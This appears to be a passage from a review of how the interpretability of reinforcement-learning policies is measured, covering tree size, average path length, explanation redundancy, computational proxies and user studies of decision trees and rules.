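This makes sense for keeping the average reward high, but it may be less suitable for someone who reads the tree to find out what happens in an emergency. Emergencies are rare, so the branches that handle them get few visits. Ringer and Tokic note that some rarely visited nodes are crucial to the reward, and their method tries to protect them. But if a rare failure barely affects the average, pruning can remove the branch that prevents it. The tree is then easier to read, but its policy is slightly worse in the situations a safety reviewer would care about.

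Papers that produce programs usually report the number of lines. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to write Python policies for the LunarLander task. The model repeatedly revised the best programs so far, using information about how they had failed. After 200 calls to the model, the best program had 59 lines. It landed successfully 70 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a neural network with about 10,000 parameters, but its average reward was lower (144 against 214). The experiments scored each candidate program on ten landing attempts. If the two success rates also come from ten attempts each, they differ by only one landing.

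Guo and colleagues name lines of code and cyclomatic complexity as measures of interpretability but report only lines of code. Their simplified excerpt of the program allows a rough count of cyclomatic complexity. The excerpt divides the descent into high, middle and low altitude and has 13 `if` tests, counting each `elif` as one. Four of these combine two conditions with "and" or "or". Under the common convention that each extra condition adds one, the excerpt has a cyclomatic complexity of 18. The full program also handles special cases for rotation speed and for the legs touching the ground, so its complexity is probably higher.

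They also claim that longer searches make programs simpler, because the number of lines fell from 80 to 59 when they increased the search from 45 calls to 200. But their results table lists 30 to 50 lines for the programs from the shorter search, and by those figures the longer search made the program longer. The table also lists two weaker search methods, whose programs were shorter still, at 20 to 40 lines. Those programs would be the most interpretable by line count alone, but they landed successfully only 16 and 22 percent of the time.

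### How to read a reward-versus-size curve

Many of these papers plot the reward of each policy against its size. Where such a curve is flat, a smaller policy does about as well as a larger one. Where it is steep, every cut in size costs reward. Bastani and colleagues report the smallest tree that reached each of several scores on Pong, where 0 means winning as many points as the opponent and 21 is a perfect score:

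| Reward | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with the older method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

With VIPER, going from a draw to a near-perfect score takes 96 extra nodes, and the last point takes another 642, so a tree that falls one point short is one-sixth the size. The table also lets readers compare the methods at equal reward, which is fairer than comparing the sizes of their best trees. It covers only the sizes tested in this experiment. The lowest depth limit was 4, and a full tree of that depth has 31 nodes, so a smaller tree might also draw.

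Vos and Verwer plot the best of six training runs for each tree size, so their curves show what a tree of that size can achieve. Someone who trains a single tree should expect worse results. Roth and colleagues average all ten of their runs, so one failed run makes the 7-node trees look worse than they usually were.

Noise can also change the shape of a curve. Ringer and Tokic describe a broadly steady decline in reward as pruning goes on, but their figures for a version of LunarLander with adjustable engine power go down and up again:

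| Leaves | Reward (± spread) |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves scored higher than those with 116 and 126. Cutting one more leaf lowered the score by 38 points, and cutting another two raised it by 17. Where pruning raised the reward on other tasks, Ringer and Tokic suggest that the larger trees were overfitted, meaning that they had picked up accidental details of their training data. Overfitting could also explain the scores here, but so could chance. If the spread is the standard deviation between landings, the 32-leaf tree's average would have a standard error of about 29 points over ten landings, or about 9 over a hundred. With the larger error, the changes in score between 29 and 33 leaves would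 be very weak evidence of a real difference between the trees.

Even without noise, a curve of reward against tree size shows how much reward a designer gives up for a smaller tree, but not how much easier the tree becomes to understand. The largest reduction in the Pong table, from 7,967 nodes to 769, may not help a reader at all, since nobody can hold either tree in mind. A cut from eight leaves to six looks trivial on the same scale but could help someone working through the tree by hand.

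Testing readers at several points along the curve would not be enough to fix this, because each point is a different policy. A 127-node tree and a 769-node tree play Pong differently. If people understood the smaller one better, that might be because it plays more simply.

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) replaces counting with a score based on whether one language model can rebuild a program from another's description of it.

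### User tests

The user study in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* had 15 participants. Each worked with three CartPole policies: a decision tree, a list of rules and a small neural network. For each policy, they had to trace through it to predict its action in five given states, then rate how understandable and usable it was. The experimenters also timed them.

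The format clearly affected the ratings (F(2,28) = 19.12, p < 0.0001), and participants rated both the tree and the rule list well above the network. They were also faster with both. The test statistic for time was 26, out of a maximum of 30 for 15 people and three formats. A value of 30 would mean that the formats ranked in the same order of speed for everyone, so the participants were close to unanimous, and the result is convincing despite the small sample.

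This result only compares trees and rule lists with networks, though. The network was also easier than a real one, because the experimenters had simplified its weights to make the arithmetic less frustrating. When participants saw the full network at the end, they consistently said they would have given up.

The experimenters asked for predictions but reported no accuracy figures, so the study doesn't show whether people made fewer mistakes with the tree. It also gives little evidence about size. The experimenters had trained trees with 2 to 32 leaves and lists with 1 to 32 rules, but they gave participants only one of each, chosen for its reward. These two policies also behaved differently on CartPole, where the tree averaged 499.5 out of 500 and the rule list averaged 414.4. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* doesn't report a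 direct test of one against the other, and such a test would not have separated the effects of format, size and behaviour.

Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) also compared formats in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*. In their system, a person describes a policy in everyday language, a neural network translates the description into a tree, and reinforcement learning improves the tree. The system then explains the improved policy to the person. Their user study compared explanations as trees, programs and text, and measured both how people felt about each format and how well they could use it. The results supported offering trees as well as text. They also suggested that different people need different formats, which is a problem for any single measure of interpretability, because a measure such as node count gives a policy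 the same score for every reader.

To gather training data for their translator, Tambwekar and colleagues asked people on a crowdsourcing site to write policies for driving a taxi or a car on a highway by filling in a blank tree with fifteen text fields, and then to describe each policy in words. This gave them 400 policies. If the fields held both tests and actions, a full tree had seven tests and eight actions, the same as the largest tree that Xiong and colleagues allow. So ordinary people can apparently write a policy of about this size when given a fixed list of tests. But writing a tree is different from reading one that an algorithm produced, because the writer knows what each branch is for.

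In the *ReShap* experiment, fifty people predicted the actions of a single tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man, in four trials. This can show whether people can follow that tree, but it can't show how a tree's size affects this, because there was no larger or smaller tree to compare. *ReShap* also prints its trees only to a depth of three but gives game scores for the full trees, so a reader who looks at a printed tree and its score would be misled about how small a policy can be and still play that well. The excerpt from the 59-line landing program has the same drawback.

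None of these three studies compared a larger and a smaller version of the same policy, so they could not separate the effect of size from the effect of behaviour. Experiments on classification trees have come closer, but those trees label individual cases and do not control anything over time.

Vos and Verwer say that merging redundant leaves "improves interpretability without affecting the policy". Each merge leaves the policy unchanged by construction, so they already have a larger and a smaller tree for the same policy, and an experiment could use the two to test whether merging improves interpretability. One group of people would get the tree from before the merge and another group the tree from after it, and both would predict the policy's action in the same states. Since the correct answers would be identical, any consistent difference in speed or accuracy would come from the extra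 branches.

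## Tracing one action and reading the whole policy

The argument that smaller policies are easier to understand has three steps. A policy with fewer nodes gives the reader less to read, which makes it easier to simulate, which in turn makes it easier to understand. Papers that cap leaves or depth usually skip the intermediate steps and claim that people can understand the tree because it is small.

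Removing nodes leaves less to read for someone who wants to understand the whole policy, as long as the author hasn't just moved them into a helper function. It doesn't necessarily help someone tracing a single action, who reads only one path. A chain with 8 leaves has about half as many nodes as a balanced tree with 16, but tracing an action can take up to seven tests in the chain, compared with four in the tree.

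A shorter policy isn't always easier to simulate. The effort of tracing one action depends on the number of tests and how hard each one is, and a single weighted sum can take longer to work out than several comparisons. Reading the whole policy also requires combining the branches, which can be difficult even when the text is short. For example, the reader may need to notice that three separate leaves give the same action for the same reason.

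The claim that someone who can simulate a policy also understands it is about people, so measuring policies cannot settle it. User tests of policies mostly check only whether people can simulate them. *ReShap* does this, as does *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), which timed 30 people trained in reinforcement learning as they inferred a tree's action in Ms. Pac-Man. Each of the four questions in *ReShap* lists values for three numbered features, such as 0.000 for "Feature 4". A participant can use these values to trace the tree correctly without knowing what Feature 4 measures.

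### Average path length

Depth gives the longest path in a tree, but most decisions may take a much shorter one. The average path length weights each path by how often the policy uses it:

average path length = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + p_L d_L

Here L is the number of leaves, dᵢ is the number of tests on the path to leaf i, and pᵢ is the share of time steps in which the policy ends at that leaf. *Shallow decision trees for explainable k-means clustering* (Laber, Murtinho and Oliveira, 2021) uses the same formula for trees that sort data into groups, with pᵢ as the share of data points in each group.

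In a balanced tree with eight leaves, every leaf is three tests from the root. In a chain with eight leaves, each test leads either to an action or to the next test, so the leaves are at depths 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7. The last seven leaves have an average depth of 34/7, or about 4.86. If the first leaf handles 90 percent of states and the other seven share the rest equally, the chain's average path length is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4.86 ≈ 1.39 tests.

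| Tree with 8 leaves | Depth | Average path, all leaves equally common | Average path, one leaf takes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Chain | 7 | 4.38 | 1.39 |

The chain is more than twice as deep, but a typical decision takes less than half as many tests. A depth limit of three would rule out the chain, even though its average path is shorter whenever its first leaf handles more than 13/27 of states (about 48 percent).

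The order of the tests in a chain strongly affects how many tests a decision takes. In the chain version of the CartPole staircase, the 15 tests start at the extremes and work inwards. If the policy keeps the pole within 0.025 radians of upright and its angular velocity within 0.1 radians per second, each decision takes eight or nine tests, compared with four in the balanced tree. This is because the most common states are in the middle of the chain.

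The shares pᵢ come from running the policy, so they describe its usual situations. Someone investigating a crash starts from the moments before it, which may be rare states with long paths. In the eight-leaf chain, the uncommon 10 percent of states take almost five tests on average. A low average path length is therefore good evidence that routine decisions are quick to check, but weak evidence that unusual ones are.

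### Explanation size

The conditions on the path to an action explain that action, but some of them may be redundant. Laber and colleagues give the example of a path that requires x₁ > 30, then x₂ ≤ 20, then x₁ > 70. Any value above 70 is also above 30, so the explanation needs only the last two conditions. They define explanation size as the number of conditions left after removing redundant ones, and average it over the leaves with the same weights as path length.

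Explanation size is never larger than path length, but it can be much smaller. For example, a chain might test one variable against 10, 20, 30 and so on, removing a small group of cases each time and leaving the largest group until last. The path to the largest group is as long as the chain, but its explanation is a single condition, such as "above 70". Laber and colleagues also list a tree with short average paths and long average explanations, which is impossible under their own definitions.

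On a dataset with 12 groups, an earlier method's tree had an average path length of about 6.2 and an average explanation size of about 5.4. Laber and colleagues' method produced the same groups with averages of 3.8 and 3.7. Both trees have one leaf per group, so leaf count doesn't reflect the improvement.

Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, use the term "explanation size" for something else, the number of different variables tested on a path. They compare two trees of the same size for diagnosing faults in electric motors. For a leaf that covers about 11,500 training examples, a standard algorithm gives a rule with three variables:

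D11 between −0.11 and 0.07, and D9 above −0.01, and D10 at most 0.03

Their own algorithm has a leaf that covers about as many examples of the same fault class, with a rule that uses one variable:

D11 between −0.01 and 0.03

This rule has an explanation size of 1 by their count but 2 by Laber and colleagues' count, because a range needs two conditions. Across 20 datasets, Souza and colleagues' algorithm reduced the average number of variables from 3.97 to 2.93, with almost the same accuracy (82.3 percent against 82.2). On some datasets, though, the reduction came with lower accuracy. For classifying poker hands, the average fell from 4.30 variables to 1.80, and accuracy from 55.0 to 52.9 percent.

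Explanations that use fewer variables can also take longer to trace, because the tree may have to test the same variable many times to narrow down its value. Souza and colleagues prove that there is always a tree that achieves the smallest possible worst-case number of variables with a depth of at most 2D + log₂ n, where D is the smallest possible depth and n is the number of training examples. With D = 5 and 1,000 examples, this bound allows a depth of almost 20. They also prove that for some datasets no tree comes close to the best value on both measures.

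None of these experiments involved readers. Both papers justify their interest in path length by citing a survey by Piltaver and colleagues. In that survey, "question depth", the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question, mattered most.

### Conditions that the rest of the tree makes unnecessary

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, look for a stronger kind of redundancy by comparing a path with the rest of the tree to find the variables that could take any value without changing the output.

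The staircase chain contains both kinds of redundancy. Suppose the pole's angle is 0.01 radians and its angular velocity is 0.05 radians per second. The reader passes nine tests before reaching "push right". Removing the tests that later ones make redundant leaves three conditions:

- the angle is at most 0.025
- the angular velocity is above 0
- the angle is above −0.025

The rest of the tree shows that the upper limit on the angle is also unnecessary, since a pole that leans further to the right gets a push to the right as well. So two conditions are enough to explain the action. The balanced tree reaches the same action in four tests, and its path reduces to the same two conditions.

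One example from Izza and colleagues is a published tic-tac-toe tree with eight leaves, produced by an algorithm designed to find the best small tree. One of its paths checks five squares, finding X in the bottom-right and top-right corners but not in the other three. The two Xs alone guarantee the prediction, so the other three checks are unnecessary. In the published trees of this type that Izza and colleagues checked, between 55 and 75 percent of paths contained at least one unnecessary variable.

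Redundancy is also common in trees from ordinary learning tools. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) found that, on average, 32.1 percent of paths were redundant in trees from one tool and 46.9 percent in trees from another. These redundant paths covered 20.1 and 37.7 percent of the possible inputs, respectively. As with path length, the result depends on whether one counts paths or the inputs that follow them.

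For some functions, no choice of tree avoids the problem. Izza and colleagues prove this for a function that outputs "yes" if at least one of m inputs is on. A driving policy that brakes if any of m sensors detects an obstacle has this form. A tree for this policy must check the sensors one at a time, in some order. If only the last one checked detects an obstacle, the path has m tests, but that sensor alone is enough to explain the braking. The decision to keep driving depends on all m sensors.

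Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means having short explanations, decision trees should not count as interpretable. This is a fair objection to treating each path as the explanation. It is less of a problem for someone tracing an action, who has to follow the whole path because they don't know in advance that, for example, two conditions on the nine-test path are enough. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) distinguishes path length from explanation length, and limits the number of decision steps without claiming that the resulting explanations are minimal.

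The redundancy is also easy to remove. One of Izza and colleagues' algorithms takes each variable on the path in turn, lets it take any value, and checks whether the tree could then give a different output. If the output can't change, the algorithm drops the variable for good. This takes very little time even for large trees, so a program could print the short reason next to each action. The tree wouldn't change, so its leaf count, depth and average path length would stay the same, but the reader would have less to remember.

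### Kohler and colleagues' comparison of 40,000 policies

Path length and explanation size work for trees, but they can't be used to compare a tree with a neural network. Kohler and colleagues wanted measures that apply to any policy and don't require a costly user study. They distilled neural networks into about 40,000 smaller policies of four types: linear policies, trees with single-variable tests, trees with oblique splits, and small neural networks. The tasks included classic control problems, simulated robots and Atari games.

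They then unfolded each policy into plain sequential Python, so that library calls no longer hid the arithmetic. For a linear CartPole policy, a library allows a programmer to write the weighted sum like this:

```
score = weights @ state
```

The unfolded version shows each multiplication:

```
score = 0.0 * position + 0.0 * velocity + 1.0 * angle + 0.5 * angular_velocity
```

The library version would look the same with four variables or four hundred, while the unfolded version gets longer with every weight. Similarly, unfolding turns a call to a library's tree predictor into nested `if` statements and writes out a separate sum for each neuron of a network.

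Unfolding also matters for measuring speed. Numerical libraries can perform many multiplications at once, which a person cannot do, so without unfolding, a timing test would partly measure how well engineers had optimized each library.

They used the average time the computer takes to choose an action with the unfolded code as a proxy for tracing one action, and the size of that code in bytes as a proxy for reading the whole policy. For an unfolded tree, the time should roughly follow the average path length, since the computer runs only the tests on one path. The size includes every branch, even those the policy never uses.

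Trees looked more interpretable than small neural networks when measured by time, but less interpretable when measured by size. For example, a balanced tree with 64 leaves needs six comparisons per action, but its text contains 63 tests and 64 actions. A network with four inputs, two layers of four neurons and two outputs has only 50 adjustable numbers. Unfolded, it takes ten lines of sums and one line that picks the higher score, but it must perform all 40 of its multiplications for every action.

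The network is smaller than the tree, and its ten lines are quicker to read in full than the tree's 127 tests and actions. But a reader who has finished the ten lines may be unable to say anything about when the policy pushes left, whereas each branch of the tree states the conditions under which it applies. Size in bytes measures how much there is to read, and Kohler and colleagues must also assume that this reflects how hard the policy is to grasp.

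Computing time has a different weakness. In plain Python, multiplying two decimals takes about as long as comparing them. A person can check whether 0.05 is above 0 at a glance but needs pencil and paper to multiply 0.4837 by 0.0213. The timing results therefore probably understate how much easier a tree is to trace by hand than a network.

How reward related to these measures depended on the task. On LunarLander, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward, and a small neural network offered the best trade-off. On Pong, a tree offered the best trade-off, and only sufficiently simple policies solved the game. A simpler policy may avoid copying accidental details of the network it imitates, though the result could also reflect how well distillation works for each type of policy. Kohler and colleagues conclude that no type of policy is best across tasks. If so, choosing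 a tree does not guarantee a good compromise between reward and simplicity, and researchers need to measure their particular policies.

### How well validated are the two measures?

Kohler and colleagues did not run a new user study. Their main evidence for the measures is that they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier work. User studies of classifiers found decision trees easier to understand than models made of mathematical formulas, which agrees with the ranking by time. Lipton argued that a compact model of another type could be easier to understand as a whole than a deep tree, which agrees with the ranking by size.

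This is weak support, because the two measures rank trees and small networks in opposite orders, so one of them would have matched the result whichever type people found easier. The match counts for more if each measure is assigned a task in advance, and Kohler and colleagues do assign one to tracing an action and the other to reading the whole policy. But Lipton argued for his point about whole models and did not test it in an experiment. Even a correct ranking of types would not show that the measures can predict whether a 16-leaf tree is easier to interpret than a 32-leaf tree, which is the kind of choice a designer usually faces.

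A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take several dozen of the 40,000 policies with a wide range of computing times, ask people to trace actions by hand, and check whether people took longer on the policies that took the computer longer. To test size, they could have people read the whole program, then hide the text and ask about the program's behaviour.

Kohler and colleagues' other evidence comes from verification, where a solver checks whether a policy can ever take a certain action in a certain range of states. For LunarLander, one might check whether the policy could push the lander towards the ground when it is already low. Verification took much longer for larger or slower networks, which shows that both measures track the computation needed to check a network's policy. They timed only neural networks, because trees need different software and the times would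 not have been comparable. The result therefore doesn't test how trees rank against networks, and it didn't involve a human reader.

### The cost of answering questions about a model

The link between verification and interpretability comes from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020). They propose that one type of model is more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is fundamentally easier for a computer to answer about the first type. They study models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, and ask four questions about them.

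| Question about a model | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the output? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee the output? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k inputs that guarantees the output? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

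"Polynomial" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems with no known polynomial-time method, and most experts believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder than NP-complete ones.

All four questions are harder to answer for neural networks than for trees, which fits the common view that trees are more interpretable. Whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the question. Finding the shortest reason for an output is easy for a linear model, because one can rank the inputs by how strongly they push towards that output and take them in that order until they suffice. The same problem is NP-complete for a tree. Izza and colleagues' algorithm is fast because it only looks for a reason from which no input can be removed, even if a different, shorter reason exists.

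Counting the "yes" cases is easier for a tree, because one can add them up branch by branch. For a weighted sum of a hundred yes-or-no inputs, no known fast method gives an exact count in every case, even though the model fits in a few lines. In a driving policy, this count would show the share of icy-road states in which the policy brakes. A policy written as a short formula can therefore be hard to summarize, even for a computer, although any single action is easy to compute.

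None of these results come from measuring people, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. They call their approach a "formal proxy" and say they compare a formal notion with the folk wisdom about a subjective one. The results also concern the worst case as models grow. A question can be NP-complete in general and still trivial for a tree with 15 tests, since a computer can try every possibility. Complexity classes therefore can't help a designer choose between 8 and 16 leaves. Barceló and colleagues' one result about size is that, under certain assumptions, determining whether changing a few inputs can change the output is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

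Kohler and colleagues cite Barceló and colleagues for the claim that the computation needed to verify a network grows exponentially with its size. Barceló and colleagues prove the less specific result that the problems they study belong to classes with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

A type of model that lets a computer answer questions quickly indirectly helps people too, because readers with the right software can investigate it more easily. Bastani and colleagues used a solver to find the fault in their Pong tree, then traced its cause by hand. For a reader with only the printed policy, the length of the path and the difficulty of each test matter more.

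### Whole episodes and loops

All the measures so far concern a single decision, but a controller makes hundreds in a row. Tracing a full 500-step CartPole episode through the balanced staircase tree would take a reader 2,000 comparisons. After every step, they would also have to work out where the cart and pole go next, using equations of motion that are not in the policy. Closed-loop behaviour depends on these equations as well as on the policy, but the policy's size doesn't include them.

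The total number of tests over an episode is also a poor measure of interpretability. A CartPole policy that drops the pole after ten steps needs only 40 comparisons with the same tree, so the worst policies would look the most interpretable. In a task with a goal to reach, such as a maze, better policies would look more interpretable, because a policy that takes a direct route finishes sooner and needs fewer tests.

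A short explanation can save readers effort when the same action continues for many steps. In the earlier example, the policy keeps pushing right as long as the angular velocity is above 0 and the angle is above −0.025. A reader who knows these two conditions can skip ahead to the moment when one of them fails. With only the nine tests on the chain's path, the reader would stop to check again when the angle rose above 0.025, even though the action would still be the same.

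Programs with loops cause a further problem. The braking rule for m sensors can be written as a loop:

```
for reading in distance_readings:
    if reading < 2 then brake and stop checking
if no reading was below 2 then drive on
```

The loop's text is the same length for three sensors as for 300. The number of tests it runs depends on the state, since it stops after one reading if the first sensor detects something close and checks every sensor if the road is clear. A tree for 300 sensors needs 300 tests, and so does the unfolded program. Unfolding makes this policy look very large when measured in bytes, although most people could understand the loop in a few seconds. The four types of policy that Kohler and colleagues measured avoid this problem because they have a fixed number of operations to write out.

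If the readings instead come from every car in view, even the length of the list changes from moment to moment. To unfold the policy, a programmer then has to choose a maximum number of cars, and the policy's measured size depends on that choice.

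## Experiments on tree size, depth and human performance

Researchers can calculate average path length, computing time and size in bytes without human readers. To test whether these measures predict human performance, they have to give people models of different sizes. Most such experiments use classification trees, which have a class at each leaf instead of an action, so the results don't cover closed-loop behaviour.

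### Eleven trees about animals

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues ran an online survey with 98 questions for *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016). The survey used 11 trees that sort animals into seven classes, such as mammals, birds and insects, using familiar attributes like whether the animal gives milk and how many legs it has. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and depths from 2 to 7. Some were binary, and others had three or four branches at each test.

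The participants were data-mining researchers, university staff and students in Slovenia and Croatia. All 69 answered the classification questions, and 52 of them finished the survey. Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

| Task | What participants did | Correct answers | Mean time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Found the class of one animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Said which attributes must change, must stay the same or don't matter if the animal is to end up in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
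| Validate | Checked whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Found the property that makes a few members of a class unusual, such as birds that don't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

Classifying an animal is like tracing one action of a policy. The discovery task is closer to reading a whole policy, because participants have to look through several branches and compare them. In two more tasks, participants gave their opinions by rating how easy each of the 11 trees was to comprehend and by comparing pairs of trees side by side.

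Piltaver and colleagues gave everyone the same questions, so they could compare each person's answers on different trees. They varied the order of the questions so that practice could not favour a particular tree, and they changed one property of the tree at a time.

### Time depends on how deep the answer is

Response time depended most on question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a participant needs in order to answer. In the classification task, this is the path length for the animal being classified. Increasing question depth by one step significantly lengthened response time in 13 of 18 comparisons and raised the question's rated difficulty in 16 of 18.

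Extra leaves slowed people down too, but the effect was weaker and disappeared when the answer was close to the root. The number of leaves mattered more relative to question depth in the validation and discovery tasks, where participants had to look at more of the tree.

Part of the effect on time in the explanation task comes from clicking, because each answer needed as many mouse clicks as the question depth. The classification questions needed only one click, so their result doesn't have this problem. That result supports using average path length, rather than tree depth, as a proxy for the effort of tracing an action.

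The effect on mistakes was much weaker. Almost everyone classified the animals correctly, and Piltaver and colleagues attributed the few errors to random slips. In the three harder tasks, people made more mistakes on deeper questions, but the increase was not statistically significant. With trees this small, an extra test clearly slows the reader down a little, but the survey doesn't show whether it also causes errors.

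Data-mining experts answered correctly more often than students, with 89 percent against 64 percent in the discovery task and 96 percent against 83 percent in the explanation task. Both groups saw the same trees, so the number of leaves or nodes cannot explain the gap.

Participants also took longer, found the question harder and made more mistakes when they had to check a negated statement about a class. This effect was larger than the effect of adding leaves, branches or depth.

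### Correlations with rated difficulty

Piltaver and colleagues also calculated how closely various counts followed the average difficulty rating of each tree. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings rise in a perfectly straight line with the count, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The last column below gives a rough 95 percent range, calculated with the standard formula for 11 independent data points:

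| Count | Correlation with rated difficulty | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 0.97 | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Nodes | 0.88 | 0.59 to 0.97 |
| Depth | 0.57 | −0.05 to 0.87 |
| Branches per test | 0.17 | −0.48 to 0.70 |

The researchers made some of the trees by pruning the same tree by different amounts, so the trees are not fully independent and the true uncertainty could be larger. Even so, leaf count has a strong relationship with the ratings across its whole range. Depth could be anything from useless to quite informative.

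For most policies, it doesn't matter whether tree size is measured in leaves or nodes, because the leaf count of a binary tree determines its node count. The two correlations differ only because some of the 11 trees had tests with more than two branches. For example, a binary tree with 9 leaves has 17 nodes, but a tree with 9 leaves and three branches at each test has only 13. The survey therefore gives no reason to prefer either measure for a tree of yes-or-no tests.

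There are several reasons to be cautious about concluding from a correlation of 0.97 that leaf count almost entirely determines how hard a tree is to understand.

Leaf count correlates with readers' average ratings, but it predicts any one reader's rating much less well, because averaging hides disagreement. Individual ratings were mostly within one level of the average on a five-level scale, so two readers could still be two levels apart on the same tree.

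The ratings also measure people's opinions of the trees rather than their ability to use them. All 11 trees had the same drawing style and subject, so size was the most visible difference between them, and some participants may have rated how big a tree looked. Larger trees did slow people down on nontrivial questions, which makes this less worrying, but the correlation for response times would not necessarily be as high as for ratings.

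The correlation covers only trees with up to 11 leaves. None of these trees had an average rating as bad as "difficult to comprehend", and Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying the results to more complex trees. The linear trend can't continue for long, because the rating scale has a maximum. People may find trees with 200 and 400 leaves equally hard to understand, in which case halving the larger tree wouldn't make it any easier.

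Participants also directly compared two trees of different depths. Both had 9 leaves and three branches at each test, but one had a depth of 2 and the other a depth of 4. On average, participants had almost no preference (0.15 on a scale from −3 to 3). Of the minority who saw more than a slight difference, about half preferred the deeper tree.

This is consistent with the finding that question depth matters most, because a reader who needs only shallow leaves never has to follow a deep tree's long paths. Tree depth seems to predict how hard the whole tree is mainly because deeper trees usually have more leaves.

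### Size compared with drawing style and names

The pairwise comparisons also covered factors that don't change a tree's size. On the same scale, 3 means that the preferred version is much more comprehensible and 1 means slightly more. Orange and Weka are data-mining programs that draw trees.

| Preferred version | Alternative | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Orange's colour-coded diagram | Plain text | 2.31 |
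| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names | Random names | 1.54 |
| Orange's colour-coded diagram | Weka's simpler diagram | 1.1 |
| Shallow branches on the left, deep ones on the right | Random order | 0.56 |

So drawing a tree as a diagram instead of printing it as text affected people's opinions more than removing six of its ten leaves did, and meaningful names had almost as large an effect as size.

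These ratings don't show that drawing style always matters more than size. Each comes from a single pair of versions, and comparing a tree of 4 leaves with one of 100 would probably have scored higher than 1.92. Participants had also spent the whole survey looking at Orange's diagrams, which Piltaver and colleagues acknowledge may have biased them towards that style.

But even if the result holds only roughly, it is a problem for papers that measure interpretability by size alone. The same policy can be shown as a diagram or as nested `if` statements, with the same number of leaves and the same path lengths, and readers may find one much easier to understand than the other.

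*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) reports a crowdsourced experiment in which people read sets of rules in different layouts. Some layouts aligned the features, so that each feature appeared in the same place in every rule. Alignment greatly reduced response time, and showing the conditions as graphics instead of symbols reduced it more moderately. Neither change made people less accurate. Neither changed the number of conditions either, so counting conditions would not have detected these improvements.

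### Metrics that weight the leaves

Leaf count treats a tree as equally hard whether its common cases are near the root or at the bottom. To reflect the difference, Piltaver and colleagues propose two metrics. The first is the formula for average path length, with a weight wᵢ that the designer can choose in place of the share of cases that reach leaf i:

c₁ = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_L d_L

The second metric, c₂, replaces the leaf's depth dᵢ with the total number of branches at the tests on the path to leaf i. A path through two three-way tests counts as 2 in the first metric and 6 in the second, because the second includes every option a reader has to choose from at each test.

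With all weights set to 1, c₁ is 24 for a balanced binary tree with eight leaves and 35 for a chain with eight leaves.

With equal weights, the correlations with rated difficulty were 0.74 for c₁ and 0.90 for c₂. This gap also comes entirely from trees with tests that have more than two branches. If every test had two branches, c₂ would always be twice c₁ and the correlations would be equal.

The correlation for c₂ rose to 0.94 when the weights were the shares of cases. For a binary tree, this version of c₂ is twice the average path length. This result is therefore the closest the survey comes to testing whether average path length predicts how hard people find a whole tree, although the sample mixed binary and other trees.

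None of these figures beats the simple leaf count's 0.97, and 11 trees are far too few to tell 0.94 from 0.97. The better argument for the new metrics is that designers can set the weights to suit readers' needs. Piltaver and colleagues suggest giving more weight to important classes. In a driving policy, that could mean a high weight for leaves where the action is braking, even if the car rarely brakes. The metric would then favour trees in which a reader can check the braking rules quickly.

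### Earlier comparisons of trees, rules and tables

A 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson is also often cited as evidence on size. Fifty students compared pairs of models and said which was more understandable. The models came from three algorithms that learn trees and three that learn rules. The students found the trees more understandable than the rules.

Later papers disagree about what this study found on size. Piltaver and colleagues cite it as evidence that understandability falls as complexity rises, while others list it among studies in which larger models could be more interpretable. Allahyari and Lavesson's own summary is more cautious than either, reporting a negative correlation between complexity and understandability "at least for one of the two studied data sets".

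This supports the usual assumption for one dataset and leaves the question open for the other. The study can't isolate the effect of size in any case, because models from different algorithms also differ in format and in the conditions they use. For example, a student might prefer the smaller of two models because it tests more sensible conditions.

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several variables. A decision table lists combinations of conditions in rows or columns, with an answer for each. Business students with no experience with these formats classified cases, checked statements about a model, and decided whether two models were equivalent. They were faster, more accurate and more confident with the tables, and also voted them the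 easiest to use.

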